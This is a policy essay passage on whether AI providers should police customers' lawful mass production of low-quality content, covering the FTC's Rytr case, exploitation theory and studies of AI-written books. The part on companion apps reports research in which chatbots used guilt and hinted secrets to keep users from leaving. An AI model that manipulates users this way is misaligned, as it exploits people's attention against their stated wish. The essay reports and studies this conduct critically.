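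The usual defence of providers is that they sell a general tool and so contribute only weakly to any particular use. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, heard versions of this in interviews with 27 people who build AI systems. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipe, which somebody else used for gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." Another, who assembled translation demos from existing components, placed the final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. Widder and Nafus found that people at every stage acknowledged possible harms but nearly always thought dealing with them was someone else's job. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

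The comparison with a pipe machine does not fit a model provider very well. The seller of a machine loses control of it, while a provider runs the model for every request and can stop at any time. The model also writes the text that the customer publishes, so it is closer to the final product than the machine is to the gun. A provider whose model is used to make 3,000 episodes a week would contribute to more than 150,000 a year. Lepora and Goodin's scale gives more weight to frequent and close contributions.

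The provider's share of responsibility is smaller for other reasons too. The customer chooses the subject and decides to publish, and a platform then shows people the result. Cobbe and colleagues argue that actors in a supply chain are not equally responsible, and that parts which could be swapped without changing the outcome are perhaps a less urgent concern. Lepora and Goodin give most weight to contributions without which the wrong would not have happened. Many models can write a passable travel guide, and if the customer could switch to another the same day, no single provider's contribution is essential in that sense.

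A company may need to justify even a weak contribution. Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity, according to a review of their book *On Complicity and Compromise* in *Ethics & International Affairs*. They want people to recognise early that they have "a case to answer", even if being complicit turns out to have been the right choice. A provider might answer, for instance, that tighter checks would shut out thousands of honest customers to inconvenience a few bad ones.

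Widder and Nafus likewise reject the idea that a developer is either in full control or not responsible at all. They suggest thinking in "probabilities and frictions" and asking what a technology makes easier or harder. One team they interviewed had removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into facial recognition, which identifies the person. Others could still build a facial recognition system, but it would take more work. A limit on automated bulk posting would work the same way.

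But in Lepora and Goodin's account, a provider can be complicit only in a wrong. The loan broker's campaign is plainly wrong, even where it is legal, and so are the fake news sites. It is hard to say what wrong the publisher of an honestly labelled, boring travel guide has committed. If there is none, badness is zero and there is no wrongful purpose to share, so the provider is not to blame however much it contributed or earned. A supporter of policing could say that dumping 500 unread guides on the public is wrong, much as littering is. Otherwise the case for policing that publisher has to rest on the economic argument, which doesn't require wrongdoing but does require *e* to be large.

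## The case for leaving it to the law and to those who publish

The publisher of the 500 honestly labelled travel guides has broken no law, and people who hold the second position think that is reason enough for the model provider not to intervene. Readers can ignore the guides, bookshops can refuse to stock them, and legislators can step in if such guides prove harmful enough.

### Who decides what business to forbid

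Legislators have to argue in public, courts can strike down their laws, and voters can remove them, whereas a provider can rewrite its usage policy overnight without the consent of anyone outside the company. That policy may also override a choice made by elected representatives. For example, a provider that banned all unsolicited bulk email would impose the EU's consent rule on American customers, even though Congress chose not to require consent.

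Critics want providers to impose some limits that a legislature could not. The First Amendment protects dull books, so Congress could not ban the 500 guides. If campaigners persuade three or four companies to refuse such work, they get much the same result, and there is no law to challenge in court.

In *LLMs should be common carriers*, the blogger vrypan (2026) compares providers with telephone companies, which could charge for access but could not decide who made lawful calls. On this view, a provider may set any price the market will bear, and customers may use the output for any lawful purpose. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone company only carries other people's words, while a provider's model writes the text itself, so the provider could reasonably want some say in what it writes.

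A dispute over military use tests the principle that the law alone should set the limits. Tsiphorah Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, recounts that the Pentagon at first accepted Anthropic's restrictions on using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused. Anyone who holds the principle has to side with the Pentagon or explain why surveillance differs from podcasts. The obvious explanation is that the stakes are higher. That weakens the principle to a presumption that providers should accept lawful business unless they have a grave reason to refuse, and bland prose about restaurants would hardly count as one.

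### A few companies as judges of taste

The presumption matters more when few companies decide what to refuse. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the market for business customers at the end of 2025. A publisher that rejects a novel affects one author, who can try elsewhere. If those three providers all refused a kind of writing they disliked, they could make it much harder for anyone to produce it with AI.

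Critics also have a poor record of predicting what people will come to value. Weedon and colleagues note that tabloids, pulp fiction, memes and reality television all met with contempt before scholars found social or cultural importance in them. Italian Brainrot may prove to be a recent example. It is a series of absurd characters, such as Ballerina Cappuccina, a ballerina with a coffee cup for a head, that people remixed all over TikTok in early 2025, partly to parody AI slop. Artificial faces can also have serious uses. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, media organisations had two AI-generated presenters read reports by human journalists, which helped shield the journalists from a government crackdown. A provider that refused to generate cheap synthetic news presenters in general would have stopped that programme too.

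Weedon and colleagues leave open whether AI slop belongs in this tradition or whether its scale makes the comparison misleading. The argument is also weakened by the fact that critics have revalued only some tabloids and some pulp, and most of the rest is forgotten. One of a week's 3,000 podcasts could turn out to matter without all the others existing. Defenders can answer that nobody knows in advance which one it will be. They can also cite research by Chantal Shaib and colleagues, which Weedon and colleagues summarise. It found that professional editors gave most weight to style and relevance when judging whether news articles were slop, but to accuracy and structure when judging answers to questions. A provider that applied one standard of quality to all its customers would therefore misjudge many of them.

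Civil liberties groups have long made a related argument about the companies that keep the internet running. Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content* is a statement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and 56 other organisations. It covers internet providers, domain registrars, web hosts and payment companies, but not AI models. The groups argue that such companies have only blunt tools. A web host, for example, usually can't remove a single post as a social network can, and has to drop the whole site. They say the people affected often have no way to appeal, and the less powerful suffer most. They also warn that once a company has built a way to intervene, governments and private interests demand to use it for their own ends.

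Only part of this carries over to model providers. A provider's tools are less blunt than a web host's because it can decline a single request, slow an account down or send a warning. It also has a contract with the customer and can explain its decision and hear an appeal. But the customer's own users have no such contract, and a small business may lose a service it depends on without learning which company upstream objected. The warning about outside demands applies in full, since a government that dislikes a satirist could ask a provider to use its rule on low-quality content against the satirist.

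The EFF itself limits the argument in a separate post (2022), which sorts services by how hard they are to replace. It argued that operators of undersea cables should be neutral about content because the cables have no substitute, and that payment processors and app stores should be neutral because few businesses have a realistic alternative. Payment companies have already pressed shops to drop lawful games. The EFF excluded services that customers can easily replace, warning that calling them infrastructure can lend "an unjustified cloak of protection" to anti-competitive business models.

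By that test, a model that writes travel guides is probably not infrastructure, because many other models can do the job. A refusal that the publisher can get around in an afternoon does little harm to the publisher and little good for the public. The more effective a provider's refusal is, the stronger the case for requiring the provider to be neutral.

### Drafts and finished work

A provider sees what a customer generates, which may differ greatly from what the customer publishes. Weedon and colleagues note that people often generate many versions and never share most of them. Because the provider would have to judge before the work was finished, it could mistake a novelist who tries 300 openings and keeps one for someone uploading 300 bad stories.

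The publisher knows which versions it kept. The distribution platform sees how many people stop listening, how many complain, and how many near-identical items the same account uploaded that day. It can respond more gently than a provider can, by showing an item to fewer people or refusing to share advertising money, as YouTube has done with some automated channels. The same video can mean different things depending on who posts it. Weedon and colleagues contrast a teenager trying out a tool with a clickbait business and a fraud network, and the platform has far more evidence than the provider about which one posted the video.

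But a platform can understand the problem and still not want to solve it. Platforms sell advertising, so a poor video that holds people's attention earns them money like any other. Meta has even launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated video. Leaving the matter to those who publish means, in part, leaving it to companies that profit from the volume.

### The Rytr case

The distinction between drafts and published work was central to the main American legal test of these arguments. Rytr was a small company that sold an AI writing assistant. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused it of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices.

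According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Rytr offered 43 kinds of writing, including emails, story plots and, from April 2021, "Testimonial & Review". The user chose a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three reviews. When one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", the tool invented a review by a thrilled dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. Twenty-four of them each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 for "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute around the clock, at less than a tenth of a cent each.

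The FTC brought two charges. The first relied on a theory called "means and instrumentalities", which holds that a company breaks the law if it gives others the means to deceive the public. The theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case against Winsted Hosiery, a manufacturer that sold shops clothing falsely labelled as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. The second charge was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits elsewhere do not outweigh it. The FTC argued that the review tool had almost no legitimate use and would "pollute the marketplace with a glut of fake reviews".

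Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations (Nelson Mullins, *Rytr or Wrong*). The December 2024 final order barred it from offering any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. The trade group TechNet, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had called the action "overbroad" (MediaPost, *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*). In a letter to consumer groups, the FTC (2024) stressed the tool's design, which let people generate thousands of convincing reviews of a product with almost no input.

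Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and word processors. In earlier cases, the supplier had either made false claims itself or sold something with no honest use, such as punch boards for illegal lotteries. Rytr's tool, however, could help a customer write an honest review. Ferguson argued that the supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. A court had applied that rule to the Waltham Watch Company, which did nothing even though it knew that a firm licensed to use its name on clocks was misleading buyers. By contrast, in 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for what people copied on its video recorders, because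 the machines had substantial lawful uses.

In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) focused on the unfairness charge. The FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of these reviews, so it was treating drafts as finished work. Holyoak argued that offering three versions to compare made little sense if Rytr expected users to post them blindly. Even a wrong draft could be useful, because a dog owner who reads that the shampoo reduces shedding might remember that their own dog now sheds more, and say so.

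The dissenters' view later prevailed. Ferguson became chairman, and in July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. On 22 December 2025 the FTC voted 2–0 to cancel the Rytr order, with the company's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners adopted most of the dissents' reasoning. They accepted that suppliers can be liable if they know about a customer's deception, but found that high volumes alone did not show such knowledge.

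That last finding is open to doubt. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 39,200 reviews of replica handbags in a month, and the figures came from Rytr's own records. A court might have decided that Rytr had reason to know. But no court considered the question, because Rytr agreed first to the order and then to its cancellation. The two outcomes mostly reflect who sat on the commission, and later commissioners could return to the 2024 view.

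The case also settles less about general-purpose models than either side might wish. The FTC objected to a feature that Rytr had built and named for writing reviews. Even the 2024 order seems to have left the company free to sell a general writing assistant that could draft a review on request. The suspected wrong also involved deception. A customer who posts fake reviews breaks the law, and its supplier may have helped, but the publisher of an honestly labelled travel guide deceives nobody, so the provider has not assisted a violation. Finally, the commissioners were arguing about what the government could punish. The 2025 decision does not stop a company from choosing to withdraw a feature or drop a customer, and Rytr had stopped offering the review tool before the dissenters wrote.

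Ferguson's test may discourage providers from monitoring their customers. A provider that watches closely is more likely to learn that a customer is deceiving people, and could be liable from then on, while one that never looks is safer unless a court decides that it should have known. The FTC has meanwhile turned to the businesses that publish fake reviews, as Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes, and has sent letters under a 2024 rule on consumer reviews. This approach is close to what the second position recommends.

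### What other laws require of providers

Other legislators have put more duties on providers, mostly about labelling. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise it. Publishers who use AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act thus leaves human review to the publisher, whereas AI21 once made it a condition of using its model.

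China already requires providers to act against customers' illegal activity. Since September 2025, it has also required them to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Distribution platforms must check for the metadata label.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, goes furthest towards making providers police their customers. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. If such a provider licenses its system to another company and learns that the company has disabled the disclosure, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Act does not limit how many bad videos a customer can make with the disclosure in place.

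None of these laws limits volume or sets a minimum standard of quality. Supporters of the second position see this as evidence that legislators have considered AI-generated content and chosen to require labels without restricting how much is produced. Critics can reply that these laws are recent and that nobody yet knows whether labels are enough.

### When the provider is also a competitor

When the law does not require policing, any policing is up to the provider, which may have interests of its own. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the case of Windsurf, a startup whose programming tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, though the purchase never went through. Less than a month after that report, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose its direct access to Claude within five days. Jared Kaplan,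 an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also selling its own programming tool, Claude Code.

Anthropic was open about its reason in the Windsurf case, which did not involve poor content. But a provider with a vague rule against low-quality mass production could be less open, and a startup whose requests slowed down might never find out why. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot easily see how a provider ranks its customers' requests, and that a provider can attribute slower service to capacity, safety or "abuse prevention".

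Providers have also competed with the makers of slop. OpenAI ran Sora, an app for AI-generated video, until it announced the app's closure in March 2026. If it had banned customers from mass-producing video during that time, it would have removed rivals to its own app, whatever its motives. No source described here documents a provider using a spam or quality rule this way, so the argument rests on incentives and opportunity.

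Ramzanali and Rajan propose a law requiring providers to treat similar customers alike in access, speed, price and quality of service. It would make exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, and they also consider it legitimate to slow down "identified spammers". In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) make a similar case and report that the European Commission recently decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act, the EU's main law on dominant platforms, to generative AI services.

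### The right to refuse

The usual reply to these worries is that a private company may choose its customers. Brookings notes that in the United States, even a monopolist's refusal to deal with a competitor is not necessarily illegal. The First Amendment restricts the government and leaves companies free to turn down work. A provider that dropped the publisher of the 500 guides would probably break no American law, as long as it honored its contract and did not discriminate on grounds such as race.

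The reply is a problem for anyone whose whole case is that mass production is lawful. If a customer may flood a bookshop because no law forbids it, a provider may refuse to help for the same reason. Defenders of the customer then have to argue from the difference in power. Three companies with nearly 90% of a market could close down a line of business, whereas one publisher of bad guides is a nuisance to readers.

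Whether they could do so in practice depends on what other models the customer can use. Brookings argues that a developer cut off by one provider can usually move to an equally capable model, and could use Chinese open-weight models even if all the large American providers refused. Travel guides don't need the best model available, so their publisher has more options than Windsurf did. The danger grows if providers adopt the same rules, and Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 jointly recommended prohibiting spam in 2022.

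So the right to refuse resolves the legal objection, but it resolves the worry about power only while customers can switch to another provider. A neutrality law like the one Ramzanali and Rajan propose would narrow that right. A provider could still cut off a fraudster or slow down a spammer, but it would have much more trouble defending a decision to drop one publisher for dull guides while still serving another whose guides were just as dull.

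## The case for policing conduct and not quality

On the third position, a provider should police only customers' conduct. It should act when a customer deceives people, evades limits, exploits the vulnerable or imposes burdens on people who never agreed to them, and it should leave the quality of the work to readers. A provider that drops one dull publisher and keeps another can defend the choice if the two behaved differently, for example if the first claimed that its guides were written by 40 local experts who do not exist. A well-written fake news site would still break the rule because it deceives its readers.

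### Who is behind the content, and what they do with it

Weedon and colleagues describe a similar idea for distribution platforms, which they call an "actor–behavior lens". Since a hobbyist and a fraud network can post identical videos, a platform has to consider who runs the account and what they do with the videos, such as impersonating someone, coordinating many accounts or leading viewers towards a scam.

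The idea comes from a framework for studying disinformation that Camille François published in 2019, which separates actors, behaviour and content. At the Columbia meeting, Renée DiResta, who has studied how spammers and scammers use AI-generated images, applied the framework to slop. She argued that most of what is new about abuse with AI is behaviour. One fake review hardly matters, but 10,000 do, even if all are equally mediocre. The actor's identity matters less often than one might expect. A content farm is run for advertising money whoever owns it, so learning the owner's name changes little. Identity matters more with fake reviews, because the author could be the brand, a firm it hired or a competitor.

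A model provider sees less than a platform does, but it does see the customer's instructions. A request for 200 articles about gardening reveals little, but a request to write them in the voices of 40 local reporters, each with an invented career, is evidence of deception. On this view, high volume is a reason for the provider to look more closely, but is not an offence.

Deception and evasion are fairly easy to describe, and several providers' policies already forbid both. Opening 20 accounts to get around the limit on each one is evasion, whatever the accounts produce. Exploitation is harder to describe, because someone can agree to a deal knowing all the facts, end up better off and still have a complaint.

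### What makes a lawful sale exploitative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, but it is hard to say what makes an advantage unfair. Suppose a hiker lost in the desert meets a trader who will sell a bottle of water for $1,000. The hiker agrees and is better off, since the alternative is death. The trader doesn't take too large a share of the benefit either. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, 99.9% of the gain from the sale goes to the hiker. Yet most people would say that the trader exploited the hiker.

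In 1996 the philosopher Alan Wertheimer explained the unfairness by comparing the price with the price in a competitive market where both sides are informed and neither is under undue pressure. In such a market the water might cost a dollar or two. The trader can charge $1,000 only by taking special advantage of the hiker's situation. The hiker still gains from the sale, but less than at a fair price.

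Critics object that pressure and ignorance are often harmless. Someone who forgot their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller does them no wrong, but a rescuer who demands $100,000 from a drowning swimmer does wrong the swimmer. The strength and source of the pressure therefore matter, and Wertheimer's test alone doesn't settle either. Robert Goodin instead defines exploitation as playing for advantage against people one ought to protect, whatever made them vulnerable. This definition doesn't require a market price.

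### Loans, companions and cartoons

The first case to consider is the loan broker with 50,000 personalised messages. Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that a typical payday lender charges $15 for every $100 borrowed for two weeks, or 391% a year. It adds that, for economists, whether this is unfair depends on competition. If rival lenders have driven the fee down to the cost of providing the loans, the price may pass Wertheimer's test, as long as borrowers understand what they are agreeing to.

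Most high-interest borrowers seem to know how likely they are to borrow again. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared borrowers' predictions with what they later did. The sample was 1,205 customers of 41 lending centres in Indiana (J-PAL, *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*). The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. The other three-quarters were right on average, which was very different from what 103 specialists had expected.

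So a loan at 391% may be fair, at least to an experienced borrower, but the broker's campaign can still be exploitative because of how it sells the loan. The broker has a model find each person's greatest worry and press on it, which takes advantage of people when their judgement is weakest, whatever the fee. Aiming the messages at first-time borrowers would make this worse. A plain letter offering the same loan to the same 50,000 people would be acceptable. The provider therefore doesn't need a view on interest rates, because the broker's instructions to the model would show what the messages were for.

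Wertheimer also pointed out that whether anyone else should step in is a separate question. The philosopher Allen Wood warns that blocking an exploitative deal can leave the vulnerable person worse off, because they lose an option but still have the need. Similarly, in a model by Allcott and colleagues, banning payday loans lowers welfare, while limiting repeat borrowing might raise it. *Payday loans and exploitation* (Mayer, 2003) proposes a standard for deciding when to permit an exploitative loan for the borrower's own sake. A provider can avoid most of this problem by refusing to write personalised messages that pressure borrowers, while leaving the broker free to advertise.

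Anyone who would leave the broker to the law has to consider how actively officials enforce it. According to Goodwin's *Payday and Small-Dollar Lending* (2026), the US consumer finance regulator announced in 2025 that it would not prioritise enforcing its own rule on small loans, though state attorneys general and banking regulators remained active.

Companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, are a different kind of case because the product itself pressures users. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times on each. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, for instance through guilt or by hinting at a secret. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness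 product called Flourish, made no such attempts.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages, while those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6. Curiosity drove much of that increase, and anger also led people to write back, but enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of the lines. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave. These were paid volunteers in a single conversation, so the experiment can't show how a lonely person responds after six months.

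The price of such an app may be ordinary, and its users may benefit, since earlier work by De Freitas found that companions can relieve loneliness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on exploitation doubt some philosophers' argument that if the developer was free to offer no app, an app that benefits both sides cannot be worse than nothing. Flourish suggests a practical reason to doubt it here too. An app can keep someone company without begging them to stay, so an app that begs should be compared with one that doesn't, rather than with no app.

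A provider could therefore require the developer to remove the farewell tactics and otherwise leave the product alone. Users would lose nothing unless the developer closed the app instead. That is possible, because the other five apps sold premium extras and Flourish did not. But De Freitas and colleagues found in another experiment that the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it, so a developer who dropped them might lose less than it feared.

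Automated videos for toddlers fit Wertheimer's account worst of all. The child pays nothing and agrees to nothing, so there is no price to compare. Goodin's account fits better, because a two-year-old cannot guard their own attention and the maker profits from that. However, people who make good children's television for commercial channels profit from it too.

Some of these makers also deceive people. Weedon and colleagues report that searches for Cocomelon or Peppa Pig increasingly bring up AI-made imitations, and a provider could act on those without having to show that they exploit anyone. Other makers invent their own characters, and their videos are criticised for distorted voices, nonsensical stories and possible harm to children. Paediatric researchers have raised concerns about hyperactivity and immature thinking, but Weedon and colleagues say only that such content "may carry real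 developmental costs". It is hard to call these videos exploitative without first deciding that they are of poor quality.

### Responses short of a ban

A provider that finds one of these problems has several options besides closing the account. Anthropic's policy lists some of them but does not match penalties to offences. The third position implies a rough order, starting with whatever would do the least damage if the provider had misjudged the customer.

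A warning does almost no harm to an honest customer and gives them a chance to explain. It also means the customer can no longer plead ignorance. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson argues that people exploit others only if they believe, or ought to believe, that their gains wrong someone. A developer might not have known that its chatbot was begging users to stay, but it will know after the provider sends it the transcripts. If the customer doesn't answer, the provider can slow the account, which is easy to reverse.

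The next step is to attach conditions. A provider could require a named person to check material before the customer posts it in bulk, much as AI21 once did. For toddlers' videos, an adult would have to watch each one before upload, which would be substantial but feasible work at 50 videos a day.

Providers could also require disclosure, which would address customers who mislead people about authorship but do less about pressure. A study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, cited by Weedon and colleagues, found that an AI label changed people's beliefs about who wrote a message but not how persuasive the message was. A label on the broker's messages would probably leave the borrowers just as worried. Labels also wouldn't help toddlers, who can't read them.

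Suspension makes sense for customers who ignore these steps and for those whose deception is plainly deliberate. Someone running a network of fake newspapers would mostly learn from a warning what to hide, so the provider should suspend them before hearing their side. In either case, the provider should give its reasons and let the customer appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Appeals work better under conduct rules than under quality rules because the dispute is about facts. A publisher accused of inventing 40 reporters can show that they exist, but it is hard to know what evidence would rebut a complaint that its articles are dull.

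### Three customers

The three positions are easiest to compare using three hypothetical customers, all acting lawfully. The first is a hardware retailer that generates 50,000 accurate product descriptions for its own website. The second earns its money from advertising on 40 local news sites, which it presents as independent of one another, with invented editors. The third publishes 300 weak books a month, each with a cover stating that AI wrote it and nobody checked it.

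| Customer | Police mass production | Leave it to the law and publishers | Police conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Exempt it, after checking what the text is for | Do nothing | Do nothing, or ask one question |
| News network | Refuse or suspend it | Leave it to search engines, advertisers and readers | Suspend it, then hear an appeal |
| Book publisher | Slow it, charge it or refuse it | Do nothing | Do nothing, unless it evades a bookshop's limits |

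The retailer produces by far the most items and does the least harm. If a provider policed volume alone, it would act against the retailer first, and the $5 charge from the travel guide example would cost the retailer $250,000.

If every article in the news network were accurate and well written, a provider that judged only quality would have no reason to object. A provider that judged conduct would still object, because readers who see the same claim on five of the sites would think that five newsrooms had checked it.

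The first and third positions differ only on the book publisher, and the second and third differ only on the news network. Much of the disagreement over "slop" is therefore about the publisher, the only one of the three customers who neither deceives anyone nor sells anything useful.

### The labelled flood

If 100 publishers did the same, they would release 30,000 labelled books a month, and a conduct rule would not restrict any of them. Participants at the Columbia meeting distinguished first-order harms, which someone can usually trace to a particular item, from second-order harms, which build up from many items that are each trivial. A provider that checks customers one at a time for misconduct will miss almost all second-order harms.

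Defenders of the conduct rule can answer that an honest label lets bookshops sort books and readers skip them, and that a publisher who removes the label to avoid this is practising deception. But Weedon and colleagues note that people overlook labels in busy interfaces and that technical markers are easy to remove. A bookshop that earns commission on every sale may also not want to sort by label. Defenders have to accept that much of the low-quality mass production would continue unless platforms or legislators dealt with it.

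They could argue that the flood breaks the rule against forcing burdens on others, since shoppers have to sort through those 30,000 books. But this raises the other main objection, that almost any bad product burdens someone. If a reader's wasted afternoon counts as a burden, a provider enforcing the rule is still judging quality.

A provider can distinguish conduct from quality by asking whether the burden would remain if every item were excellent. Fifty thousand unsolicited emails would still fill people's inboxes if they were beautifully written, and a small magazine that received 5,000 good stories in a week would still have to read them all. Those burdens come from the customer's conduct. The shopper's complaint is about quality, because shoppers probably wouldn't mind looking through 30,000 excellent books. A provider that acted on that complaint would have moved to the first position.

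Adopting the stricter definition therefore answers the second objection but means conceding the first. The definition also excludes the videos for toddlers that don't imitate anyone, since few parents would object to 50 good cartoons a day from the same channel. Anyone who wants providers to act against those videos has to admit to judging quality, and could fairly say that things made for small children should meet a standard that travel guides don't have to meet.

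## How much harm lawful mass production does

A quality standard for toddlers' videos, or for anything else, is easier to defend if poor content does a lot of damage. People who want providers to police mass production believe it does, while many of their critics believe most of this material goes unread and harms nobody.

The harm from lawful mass production depends on how many people come across the material, whether they chose to, and what they would have read or heard otherwise. Counting what customers produce can't measure that harm, because a travel guide that nobody opens wastes no one's time. Researchers know a fair amount about how many people buy AI-made books and play AI-made songs, but very little about what these displace.

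### Books

The fullest study of books is by the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. They used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language ebooks. Monthly releases were about 100,000 from 2020 to mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel grew fastest, with nine times as many new titles in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022.

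Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The share with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and over 60% during 2025. These figures depend on the detector's accuracy, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. As a cross-check, if AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022, its share would be close to what Pangram found.

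Readers mostly ignored these books. On average, AI books received 61% fewer ratings than human-written ones from the same category and month, and their average score was about a fifth of a star lower. Much of that gap reflects who uses AI. Newcomers and less successful authors adopted it most, and when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap in ratings was only 35–40% as large.

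A surge in new books can give readers more decent ones even if it lowers average quality. If a category goes from 1,000 new titles a month to 9,000, the 500th best may be better than before even though the typical title is worse. Reimers and Waldfogel found this pattern. The top 200 books in each category and month had not improved, but those further down the ranking had.

To estimate what this was worth, they calculated consumer surplus, the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. In the simplest version of their model, it is proportional to

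ln(1 + e^δ₁ + e^δ₂ + e^δ₃ + …)

where each δ stands for the appeal of one book. Their actual calculation also allows for books competing more closely with one another than with other purchases. Compared with a market containing only that year's human-written releases, the AI books raised surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. Under other assumptions about how easily one book replaces another, the 2025 figure ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%.

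The result could not have been negative, because every term in the sum is positive and the model subtracts nothing for the time people spend sifting. Even a very bad book adds a little value. The model also measures a book's appeal by its number of ratings, whatever their score, so a tourist who buys a guide full of closed restaurants and gives it one star counts as having benefited. The size of the gain is more informative than its sign, and it was small given that releases had tripled.

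The estimate has also changed a lot. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel thought AI could eventually raise surplus by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the research bureau that circulates the paper, reports gains of 5% to 10%, but a loss of 13% if quality had fallen without an increase in the number of titles. In a later version, with "Usage" replacing "Quality" in the title, Reimers and Waldfogel say AI books raised surplus "only modestly".

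So readers as a group have probably gained a little, provided they can easily avoid the bad books. *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, calls the wider choice "a modest social gain" on the same condition. Amazon doesn't make bad books as easy to avoid as it could. It requires authors to tell it when a book contains AI-generated text, but it doesn't tell shoppers.

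Human authors may have fared worse. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, matched 14,419 mostly self-published novels on Amazon with daily sales, excluding titles that had hardly sold. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram, an AI-text detector. Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI-generated made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales over the period studied. Their share of sales rose from almost zero in early 2023 to about a fifth by the spring of 2026. None of the novels disclosed whether it contained AI text.

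Chakrabarty and colleagues then compared what novels released in 2023 and in 2025 earned up to 90 days after publication. Among novels with no detected AI text, revenue per title fell in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre where AI text appeared latest and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from human ones, but genres differ in other ways too, so the study can't prove the cause. One of the five biggest publishers supplied the sales data, and publishers have a stake in the answer because harm to the market for human books could decide copyright cases against AI developers.

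A novelist who earns less suffers a real loss, but society as a whole may not. If a reader buys one romance instead of another, one author gains roughly what the other loses, and the reader still gets a romance. Most of the novelist's loss would therefore not count toward *e*, the harm to everyone else in the economic case for policing. Readers would eventually lose if human authors gave up writing. Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign of that by the end of 2025, since authors already publishing before 2023 had increased their output.

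Not all of these books are mass-produced. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors after each one's first substantially AI-written book, and only 311 then published faster than before. A provider that refused all book-length work would stop many people who write at an ordinary pace.

Bad books would also be hard to pick out by their prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a novel consists of rare phrases that already appear in a few older books. The average was 41.6% for AI bestsellers and 37.2% for self-published bestsellers without AI text, compared with 19.1% for winners and nominees of major literary prizes. A standard of originality strict enough to exclude the AI novels would also exclude much popular human fiction.

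### Music

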